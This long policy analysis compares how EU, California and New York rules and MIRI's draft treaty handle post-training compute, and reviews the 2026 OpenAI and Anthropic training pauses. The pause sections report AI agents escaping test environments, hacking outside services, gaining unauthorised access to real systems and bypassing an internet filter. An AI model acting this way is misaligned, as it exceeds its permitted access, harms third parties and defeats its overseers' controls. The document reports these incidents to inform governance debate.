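Adding 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the guidelines include the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on. On that reading, the company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It could still argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The original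 developer would have none of these extra duties.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. Under a fixed limit, such as the 10²³ FLOP the draft treaty sets for post-training, the owner of a small model could train on far more data than the owner of a large one. The Commission also expects modifications above its threshold to use a lot of new data and change the risks in ways the original provider couldn't foresee.

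The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may cross the threshold today. Its *General FAQ* says a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional cases and describes the high threshold as a way to support innovation. An earlier draft set a much lower threshold, around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. R1's reinforcement learning would have exceeded that by a factor of about 50, and INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning by a factor of about five.

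### California and New York count the whole history

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

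The threshold is about 33 times the compute used to train the example's original model. Reaching it would take another 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost the company around $170 million by the same arithmetic as before. Cursor's estimated addition would bring the total to only an eighth of the threshold.

A company that did cross it would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. A company with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

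The final text of New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses nearly the same definition as California's, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and the same rule on later training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

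New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring permission, but developers only have to file and pay. They don't need approval for each training run.

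| Post-training added to the example model | Share of original compute | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 5% | No provider duties | No duties |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | Provider duties, limited to the modification | No duties |
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 300% | Probably the duties for systemic risk as well | No duties |
| Just over 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,200% | As above | Transparency and incident reports; a risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |

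### Two rules that did not survive

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for fine-tuning. Under the wording in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a covered model was one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. An earlier version of the bill set the fine-tuning threshold at 25% of the original model's training compute, according to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

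For an original model at the 10²⁶ threshold, the fixed limit is 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's one third. For an original model ten times larger, it would have been 3%. The example company would never have met the fine-tuning test, because its base model was too small to be covered. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner if fine-tuning cost $10 million or more, and otherwise stayed with the original developer.

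New York's bill, as the State Senate first published it, treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, regardless of how much compute the distillation took. By the time Hochul signed the act, the rule applied only if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amendments then removed distillation from the definition altogether, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

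If the example company had trained its model on the outputs of a frontier model, the December version might have covered its largest run, at about $16 million, but not its $2 million run. It would not have covered a run as cheap as s1 either. Under the final text, a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10²⁶ FLOP. A company can now use a frontier model's outputs to improve an open model without coming under the law if it stays below that threshold, even if the result nearly matches the frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the amendments could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states.

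### What compute leaves out

The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. It uses compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it reflects both model size and the amount of training data. The proxy is especially poor for post-training. R1's small run roughly doubled V3's score on competition mathematics, while Cursor's far larger run may have added little on isolated bug fixes.

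The one-third threshold also allows more post-training as base models grow. For an open model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, an outsider could add up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming a provider, which is more than the estimated compute for training GPT-4. If four companies in turn each added 30% to the previous company's model, the last would release a model with nearly three times the original compute, although none of them had crossed the threshold. That depends on whether the Commission would treat each modified model as the next company's original, which the guidelines leave open. California's cumulative count would be harder to avoid this way.

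It isn't always clear what to count, either. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. The Commission's examples of such compute don't include generating attempts during reinforcement learning, so a company like Prime Intellect could argue that the work of three quarters of its chips doesn't count. For models with systemic risk, the count also includes compute used to generate private training data, even answers the company discards. It still excludes compute used to train a teacher model for distillation or to generate synthetic data that is already public.

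These tests don't count harnesses or running a model for longer. During the debate on SB 1047, a California State Assembly analysis described a version of the bill that defined "post-training modification" much more broadly, to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. That definition is closer to how people improve released models, but a regulator could hardly enforce a limit based on it because it would cover almost every company that builds a product on a language model.

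### Unknown compute and unwanted liability

Many developers don't disclose how much compute they used to train their models. A modifier who can't estimate the figure must use one of two fallback thresholds from the European Commission. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP.

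If the example company knows how much compute went into training the original model, it can add 10²⁴ FLOP before it becomes a provider. If it doesn't know because the original developer kept the figure secret, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and even the smallest of the three runs, at nearly five times that limit, would give it a provider's duties. A modifier can often avoid this by estimating the original compute from the model's size and training data. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

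California and New York have no fallback, and their laws also leave unclear whose compute counts. Both define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. That could mean only the developer's own compute, or it could also include the compute used to train the model it started from. For the example company, the two readings give totals only 3% apart. If the open model had itself taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the company would meet the threshold under the second reading however little compute it used itself.

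An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that counting all the compute used to train a model, including other companies' compute, could make any company that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model into a frontier developer. If only a company's own compute counts, a developer could build something near the frontier on open weights with little oversight. The article proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial business in developing AI, so that Google and Microsoft would be covered and Airbnb would not. This seems a sensible compromise, though it would leave out a small group that builds something dangerous without being an AI business. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider how easily companies can tell whether the law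 covers them, and whether outsiders can check.

Liability could also deter developers from releasing weights. SB 1047 would have obliged them to prevent downstream misuse, while SB 53 imposes no such liability, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post, raises a related worry about the duty to report on a "substantially modified version" of a model, since the original developer may never learn how an anonymous stranger changed its weights. The enacted text seems to avoid most of this problem because it requires a report from the developer that deploys the modified version. The worry would be more serious under a pause that held the original developer responsible for every later version.

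### What the rules can reach once weights are public

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, including by uploading it to a public repository. The provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. Other companies that later host the same weights don't become providers either, because only the first release counts. But if a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product for Europe becomes the provider instead.

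Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A recall can stop a company from selling a model and lead it to take down the official files, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

The American laws also focus on companies that offer models to others. Both define deployment as making a frontier model available to third parties, which includes publishing its weights. Large developers must describe their security practices only for weights they haven't released. New York's law also mentions models that operate in the state, but someone who post-trains a downloaded model at home falls far below its threshold.

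Commercial use is easier to control. A company that sells a modified model has customers, a name and usually a bank account, so regulators can demand documents from it or fine it. If the company runs the model for its customers, regulators could also order it to stop, provided a law gave them that power. They would probably find the largest of the three runs in the example through sales of the model, because few people spend $16 million on a model without selling it. For models that people share anonymously, a government could require repositories to remove certain modified versions, which would make them harder to obtain.

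## The MIRI draft treaty: a separate limit on post-training

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban post-training above a fixed amount of computation. Europe, California and New York set no such limit, but they impose duties on a company once it crosses a threshold. MIRI's governance team published the draft in November 2025 as an example for governments to negotiate over, and said that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

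The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would inspect sites and update the definitions. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They call the numbers in the draft best guesses that need further study.

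### Three thresholds and a limit on chips

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Smaller runs need approval and monitoring if they exceed 10²² FLOP, and runs below that need no approval. An 8-bit operation counts in full, although it does less work than a 16-bit operation.

Under a separate hardware rule, any connected group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners of larger clusters could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

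Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. The table applies the same calculation to the other thresholds. The last column uses the slower pace that DeepSeek's chips achieved in pretraining V3, about a sixth of their peak.

| Computation | What the draft does above this level | 16 H100s at half of peak | 16 H100s at DeepSeek-V3's pace |
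|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 23 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bans post-training | 73 days | Nearly 8 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans all training | 2 years | Over 6 years |

Hobbyists are unlikely to cross 10²² FLOP by accident. A 10²⁴ run on undeclared chips would take two years, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. The post-training limit is less protected, because the largest cluster that may stay unmonitored could reach it in ten weeks. That chip time would cost about $56,000 at the $2 an hour used in earlier estimates, or $180,000 at V3's pace. Memory would make the largest models harder to train this way. V3's weights alone fill about half the 1,280 gigabytes on 16 H100s, and training needs several times as much memory as the weights.

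For monitored runs, developers would have to give the technical body supervised access to all their training code and data, with an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour looked worrying. It could also exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

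### Why existing models get a tighter limit

The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect as post-training. If DeepSeek's V3 had existed by then, the extra pretraining behind V3.1 would have counted as post-training, whatever the company called it. The definition also covers training that follows a newer model's pretraining, although Scher and colleagues write that the 10²³ limit is meant for older models.

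MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft treaty uses computation as a proxy. The general limit is slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI expected models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and wanted to leave some room for algorithms to improve.

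According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many had open weights, so Scher and colleagues considered it infeasible to stop people from using them. They thought a treaty could stop people from modifying them heavily, because a large post-training run needs many chips for a long time. There is also good reason to allow these models less further training, since they start from a point that no new model could legally reach. The paper gives no calculation for setting the limit at 10²³ FLOP rather than 3 × 10²² or 3 × 10²³.

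Because the limit is fixed, it restricts large models more than small ones. By the rule of thumb used for V3's pretraining, 10²³ FLOP would train V3 on about 450 billion more tokens, or 3% of its original pretraining text. The same compute would train GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller model behind INTELLECT-3, on 1.4 trillion. The European Union's threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute avoids this difference, but for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it is 330 times the MIRI limit.

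### Which cases the limit would catch

The table applies the draft to cases from earlier sections, as if the treaty had taken effect just before each case began. Where only chip-hours are public, the estimate assumes V3's pace.

| Case | Estimated computation (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| s1, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Free |
| R1 distilled into a 70-billion-parameter model | 5 × 10²¹ | Free |
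| INTELLECT-3, fine-tuning before RL | 1.6 × 10²² | Monitored |
| ProRL, long RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 1.8 × 10²² | Monitored |
| R1's own RL | 4.6 × 10²² | Monitored |
| R1-Zero's RL | 0.8 to 1.1 × 10²³ | On the limit |
| Extra pretraining for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.9 × 10²³ | Banned |
| Extra pretraining for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 × 10²³ | Banned |
| Post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 | At least 3 × 10²³ | Banned if one run |
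| Cursor's training for Composer 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

The limit would have blocked both versions of Composer, whose training far exceeded it. Cursor trained Composer 2 in two main stages, at least one of which must have exceeded the limit many times over. Under the draft, DeepSeek would also have had to skip its later updates to V3 or make them much smaller.

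The draft's limit on post-training would have done little about the largest single gain in the series. R1-Zero made that gain, in competition mathematics, with about as much computation as the limit allows, and the run that produced R1 used less than half that much. The limit applies to each run separately, and the draft, unlike California's law, has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. Even if inspectors had added the two runs together, for a total of 1.6 × 10²³, DeepSeek could have met the limit of 10²³ by training for somewhat less time. Under Toby Ord's rough rule of 15 points for every tenfold increase in RL, that cut would have lowered the score by about three points.

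The limit hardly matters for small models. Khatri and colleagues' longest run on an 8-billion-parameter model took 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP if their chips ran as fast as V3's. Their fitted curve implies that the model had made about 97% of its possible gain by the time it reached the limit.

How inspectors count computation could change how much RL the limit allows. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and names RL as an example, so the natural reading includes the computation spent on generating attempts. Prime Intellect's RL for INTELLECT-3 used about 200 GPU-hours per update. The run would have reached the limit after about 450 updates if all of that computation counted, or about 1,800 if only the quarter of the chips that adjusted the weights counted. The technical body would have to settle this early, since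 generating attempts can take most of the computation in RL.

Adding a harness to a model or running it for longer would fall outside all three thresholds because neither changes the weights. The technical body could test models made within the limits, and Scher and colleagues want it to watch for new ways to make old models more capable, such as better prompts. If an old model improved greatly this way, the body could propose tighter thresholds.

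### Restricting research on better methods

A limit on computation stops working if people find ways to get much more from the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a run at the post-training limit could achieve after two years what a run nine times larger achieves today. Single inventions can bring larger jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. They are especially concerned about inventions that make better use of fine-tuning or inference, since these could arrive with little warning. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on V3 is a fair example of such an invention.

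Article VIII therefore restricts research in four areas. One is better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computation needed. The others are methods for training across scattered, unmonitored sites, improvements in manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. The technical body would classify each restricted project as prohibited or as controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, publish or teach it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

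Khatri and colleagues' RL recipe, DeepSeek's sparse attention and Magic's cheaper pretraining could fall under these rules. A harness that helps an open model approve budget requests probably wouldn't. Systems such as Land's puzzle solver or the Darwin Gödel Machine are harder to classify, because the list in Article VIII refers to training methods but the notes extend the prohibition to algorithms used in inference.

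To check compliance, countries would interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people advance the frontier. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Post-training is much more accessible to that larger group than frontier pretraining is. Prime Intellect needed a team of 22 for INTELLECT-3, and s1 needed only 1,000 examples and a few hours of chip time. The research rules would therefore be hardest to verify for post-training, which the separate limit covers.

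The list of approved techniques also helps inspectors detect restricted research, because an unknown method in a monitored run would be evidence of it. The list wouldn't help with runs below 10²² FLOP, because nobody inspects their code.

### How other proposals treat post-training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which only the MIRI draft sets a strict numerical limit on post-training. Four of the eight set compute thresholds, and the other four concentrate on verification.

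The other three bans start at higher levels. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use controls on chips to prevent training runs above a threshold. The survey also covers *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a licence or monitoring from | Rule for post-training |
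|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No threshold | No separate limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate limit |

If these bans applied to each run separately, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover only Composer 2.5 among the cases above, and one of 10²⁷ would cover none. *A Narrow Path* is better targeted, because its rule depends on whether a change makes the model more capable. But somebody would have to judge every modification, and a run as small as s1's could fall under the rule.

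There is still a reasonable case for starting with large training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that computation is measurable and essential for frontier models, already appears in laws, and lets regulators act before a dangerous ability emerges. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier treaty draft, made a single worldwide cap its main provision. Even MIRI considers limits on large runs a solid start, though not enough on their own, because better algorithms and hardware steadily reduce the computation needed. It expects countries to begin with transparency and advance notice of major runs and agree on binding limits later.

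Some people would try to evade any limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A high cap on large runs is therefore easier to enforce than a low limit on post-training. But the cap alone would not prevent most of the gains described in earlier sections, so a government that started with the cap would have to decide how long it could wait before adding the post-training limit.

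### When running a model would need control too

All the proposals become harder to enforce if a dangerous model already exists. Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, explained why in 2026. His argument for letting people keep running existing models holds only while none of them is catastrophically dangerous. The term covers models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify into either kind.

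If a laboratory trained a catastrophically dangerous model, deleting it would not restore the earlier situation. Frontier training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with many versions saved at different stages. The developer might secretly keep a copy, and could extract one from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. Even if every copy were deleted, other governments could not confirm it. Barnett therefore thinks that training such a model should lead at least to monitoring of the developer's inference and surveillance for leaked weights, but warns that even this might come too late.

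Published weights would make the problem much worse. Governments would have to find and monitor every cluster able to run the model, including small ones. They could look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. Barnett considers either task far more costly than preventing the training. Scher and colleagues agree that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

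The freedom to run open models depends partly on the post-training limit. If a model becomes dangerous after some amount of further training, leaving it public is safe only while nobody can do that much training. Under the draft, anyone may train a public model further with up to 10²² FLOP without supervision, and may freely improve its harness. A government that wanted to leave inference on a model unrestricted would have to test the model after both kinds of improvement and add a margin for methods that nobody had found yet.

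Barnett also admits that nobody knows how to recognise when a model becomes too dangerous, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty can support waiting, since a government could impose heavy costs to prevent a danger still many years away.

### Objections to the limits and their cost

The most common objection to compute thresholds is that they go out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that progress in algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They want expert panels to revise the threshold regularly, and they suggest lowering it when a model reaches a given score with less computation than before. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China could block approval.

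Toby Ord's objection about inference is harder to address by adjusting the limits, because the extra ability comes from running a model for longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inference scaling may already be weakening the link between training computation and capability. In 2025 they thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it inadequate.

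Scher and colleagues themselves say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. One of their precedents for the research ban is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether that rule violates the constitutional protection of speech remains unresolved. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing better training algorithms would raise the same question for a far larger group of researchers. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research.

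Scher and colleagues acknowledge the other drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, companies and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They reply to the last concern that continued racing is more dangerous, because it could put a superintelligence under the control of one to ten people.

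The strength of that reply depends on how likely a catastrophe is thought to be. The paper argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. Someone who considered the risk far smaller, or expected safety research to succeed within a few years, could reasonably reject a halt that might last decades. The case for limiting post-training also depends on accepting the need to halt capability growth. For someone who does, the case is strong, because the examples in earlier sections show that a cap on pretraining would not be enough.

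### The 2025 numbers in December 2026

MIRI's May 2026 summary of the draft kept the same thresholds, although algorithms had improved and the models that a treaty would inherit were stronger. If the estimate of threefold annual improvement is right, a limit that was suitable in late 2025 should be about a third as high a year later, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 3 × 10²² for post-training. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress as high as 60-fold a year. At that rate, the post-training limit would have to fall in a year to about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in little more than a day, and the scheme would no longer be workable.

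Magic's results suggest that better algorithms have already used up much of the margin that Scher and colleagues left for them in the general limit. Magic claims to have matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer model, with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the limit. If the claim holds up, a team could ask permission under the draft to pretrain a model that strong, though inspectors could refuse if Magic's methods were not on the approved list.

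The treaty's effective date would matter as much as its thresholds, because every model that existed by then could stay in use. A treaty signed today would allow continued use of Kimi K3.1 Pro and another 10²³ FLOP of training on it. Moonshot has already put that model through large-scale RL, so a run of that size would probably improve its mathematics and programming only slightly. It could add more in fields that Moonshot neglected or deliberately left out, such as cybersecurity.

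Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, is just over the chip limit. Even heavily compressed, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster that held the whole model in its chips' memory would therefore have to be in a monitored facility, even if its owner only wanted to run the model. Slightly stronger compression would bring the model under the limit, and smaller open models are already well under it.

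The judgement that existing models are safe to run also dates from August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially through inference. That is harder to assume in December 2026. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI reports that AI already contributes to designing the company's models. He was describing closed models, but the best open weights are only about three months behind the best public models.

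Lowering the thresholds would also require stricter control of small clusters. Sixteen H100s could reach a post-training limit of 3 × 10²² FLOP in about three weeks, compared with ten weeks for the present limit. Scher and colleagues already expect that the chip limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, which would double the three weeks to six. They expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be difficult to find, so each reduction in the chip limit would add small sites that inspectors probably couldn't locate.

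## The company pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

No government imposed a pause on AI training in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work four times in the second half of the year. Both companies call this pacing the frontier. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines the phrase in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when developers build AIs above a set level of capability, either in one country or worldwide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

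### What each company stopped

OpenAI's August halt followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments, probe them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes the halt to early evidence that the coming GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The company's largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

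Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cyber safeguards for a test, and a misconfigured environment gave them internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and the higher-risk environments in which it trains those models by RL. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until Anthropic could review them by hand or update its monitoring tools, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

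OpenAI's second halt was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. An Associated Press report from the same week linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

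Anthropic announced the fourth halt on 30 November, and it was the only one to affect pretraining.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cyber evaluations, for unreleased models | Lower-risk RL | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
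| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Work on weaker models | Until OpenAI was confident of its safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and product releases | At least six weeks, to January |

Whether to stop RL or pretraining depends on where the danger arises. During pretraining a model only predicts text, so it cannot attack anyone's computers. During RL it acts in simulated workplaces, often with tools, and is rewarded for finding a way to succeed. If the environment is not fully isolated, a training run can become a real attack. After the summer's incidents, both companies could reduce that danger by repairing the environments, and they restarted most of the work as soon as they had.

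Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model as a precaution, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and repairing a test environment would do little to achieve either goal.

None of the four halts used a compute threshold. The companies decided what to stop based on the model's capability and the environment's risk, which a company can judge more easily than an outside inspector can. A government that copied the August halts would restrict post-training directly, which the limits on large runs in most proposals would not do. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that neither company came close to the broad and lasting halt that the campaign group PauseAI wants. It also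 suggests that halting RL environments was a much bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than halting cyber evaluations.

The halts applied only to the companies' own work, so they did not affect weights that were already public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while Anthropic was holding back its next base model, and Amazon released Ergo's weights the day after Amodei announced the delay. Anyone could have continued training these models during the halts.

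Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer halts were a good first step. He wanted all the leading companies to follow predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, instead of making ad hoc decisions, and said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### What a six-week delay is worth

In the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is prepared to extend it if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to the Associated Press story in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

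The delay came with other changes that may slow progress more than the delay itself. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

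The AI Futures Project estimated how much the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. That is between one and two hours for each day of delay. The effect is probably this small because research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's staff have learned since November. Amodei's claim can still be true, because it concerns Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. A company could lose much of its lead in six weeks even if the date on which somebody builds a dangerous system hardly changes.

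Amodei also announced an experiment that Lifland considers more useful. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring all the leading companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next.

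Lifland's model compares how the two periods affect two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research and development. The second is an AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to automating nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
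| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement of a model. Even so, the comparison suggests that restricting how companies use a model in research can slow progress more than a one-off delay in training. The waiting period wouldn't help with public weights, because nobody can make people wait to use a model they have downloaded.

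Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that no outsider can verify the delay. Only Anthropic knew when pretraining was due to start, and only Anthropic will decide when the security work is good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its sales. The post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

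One commenter on LessWrong suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power to post-train them, which would make the pause part of a normal cycle. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. No public evidence settles the matter, but a company could fully comply with a pause on pretraining alone while using all its chips for RL.

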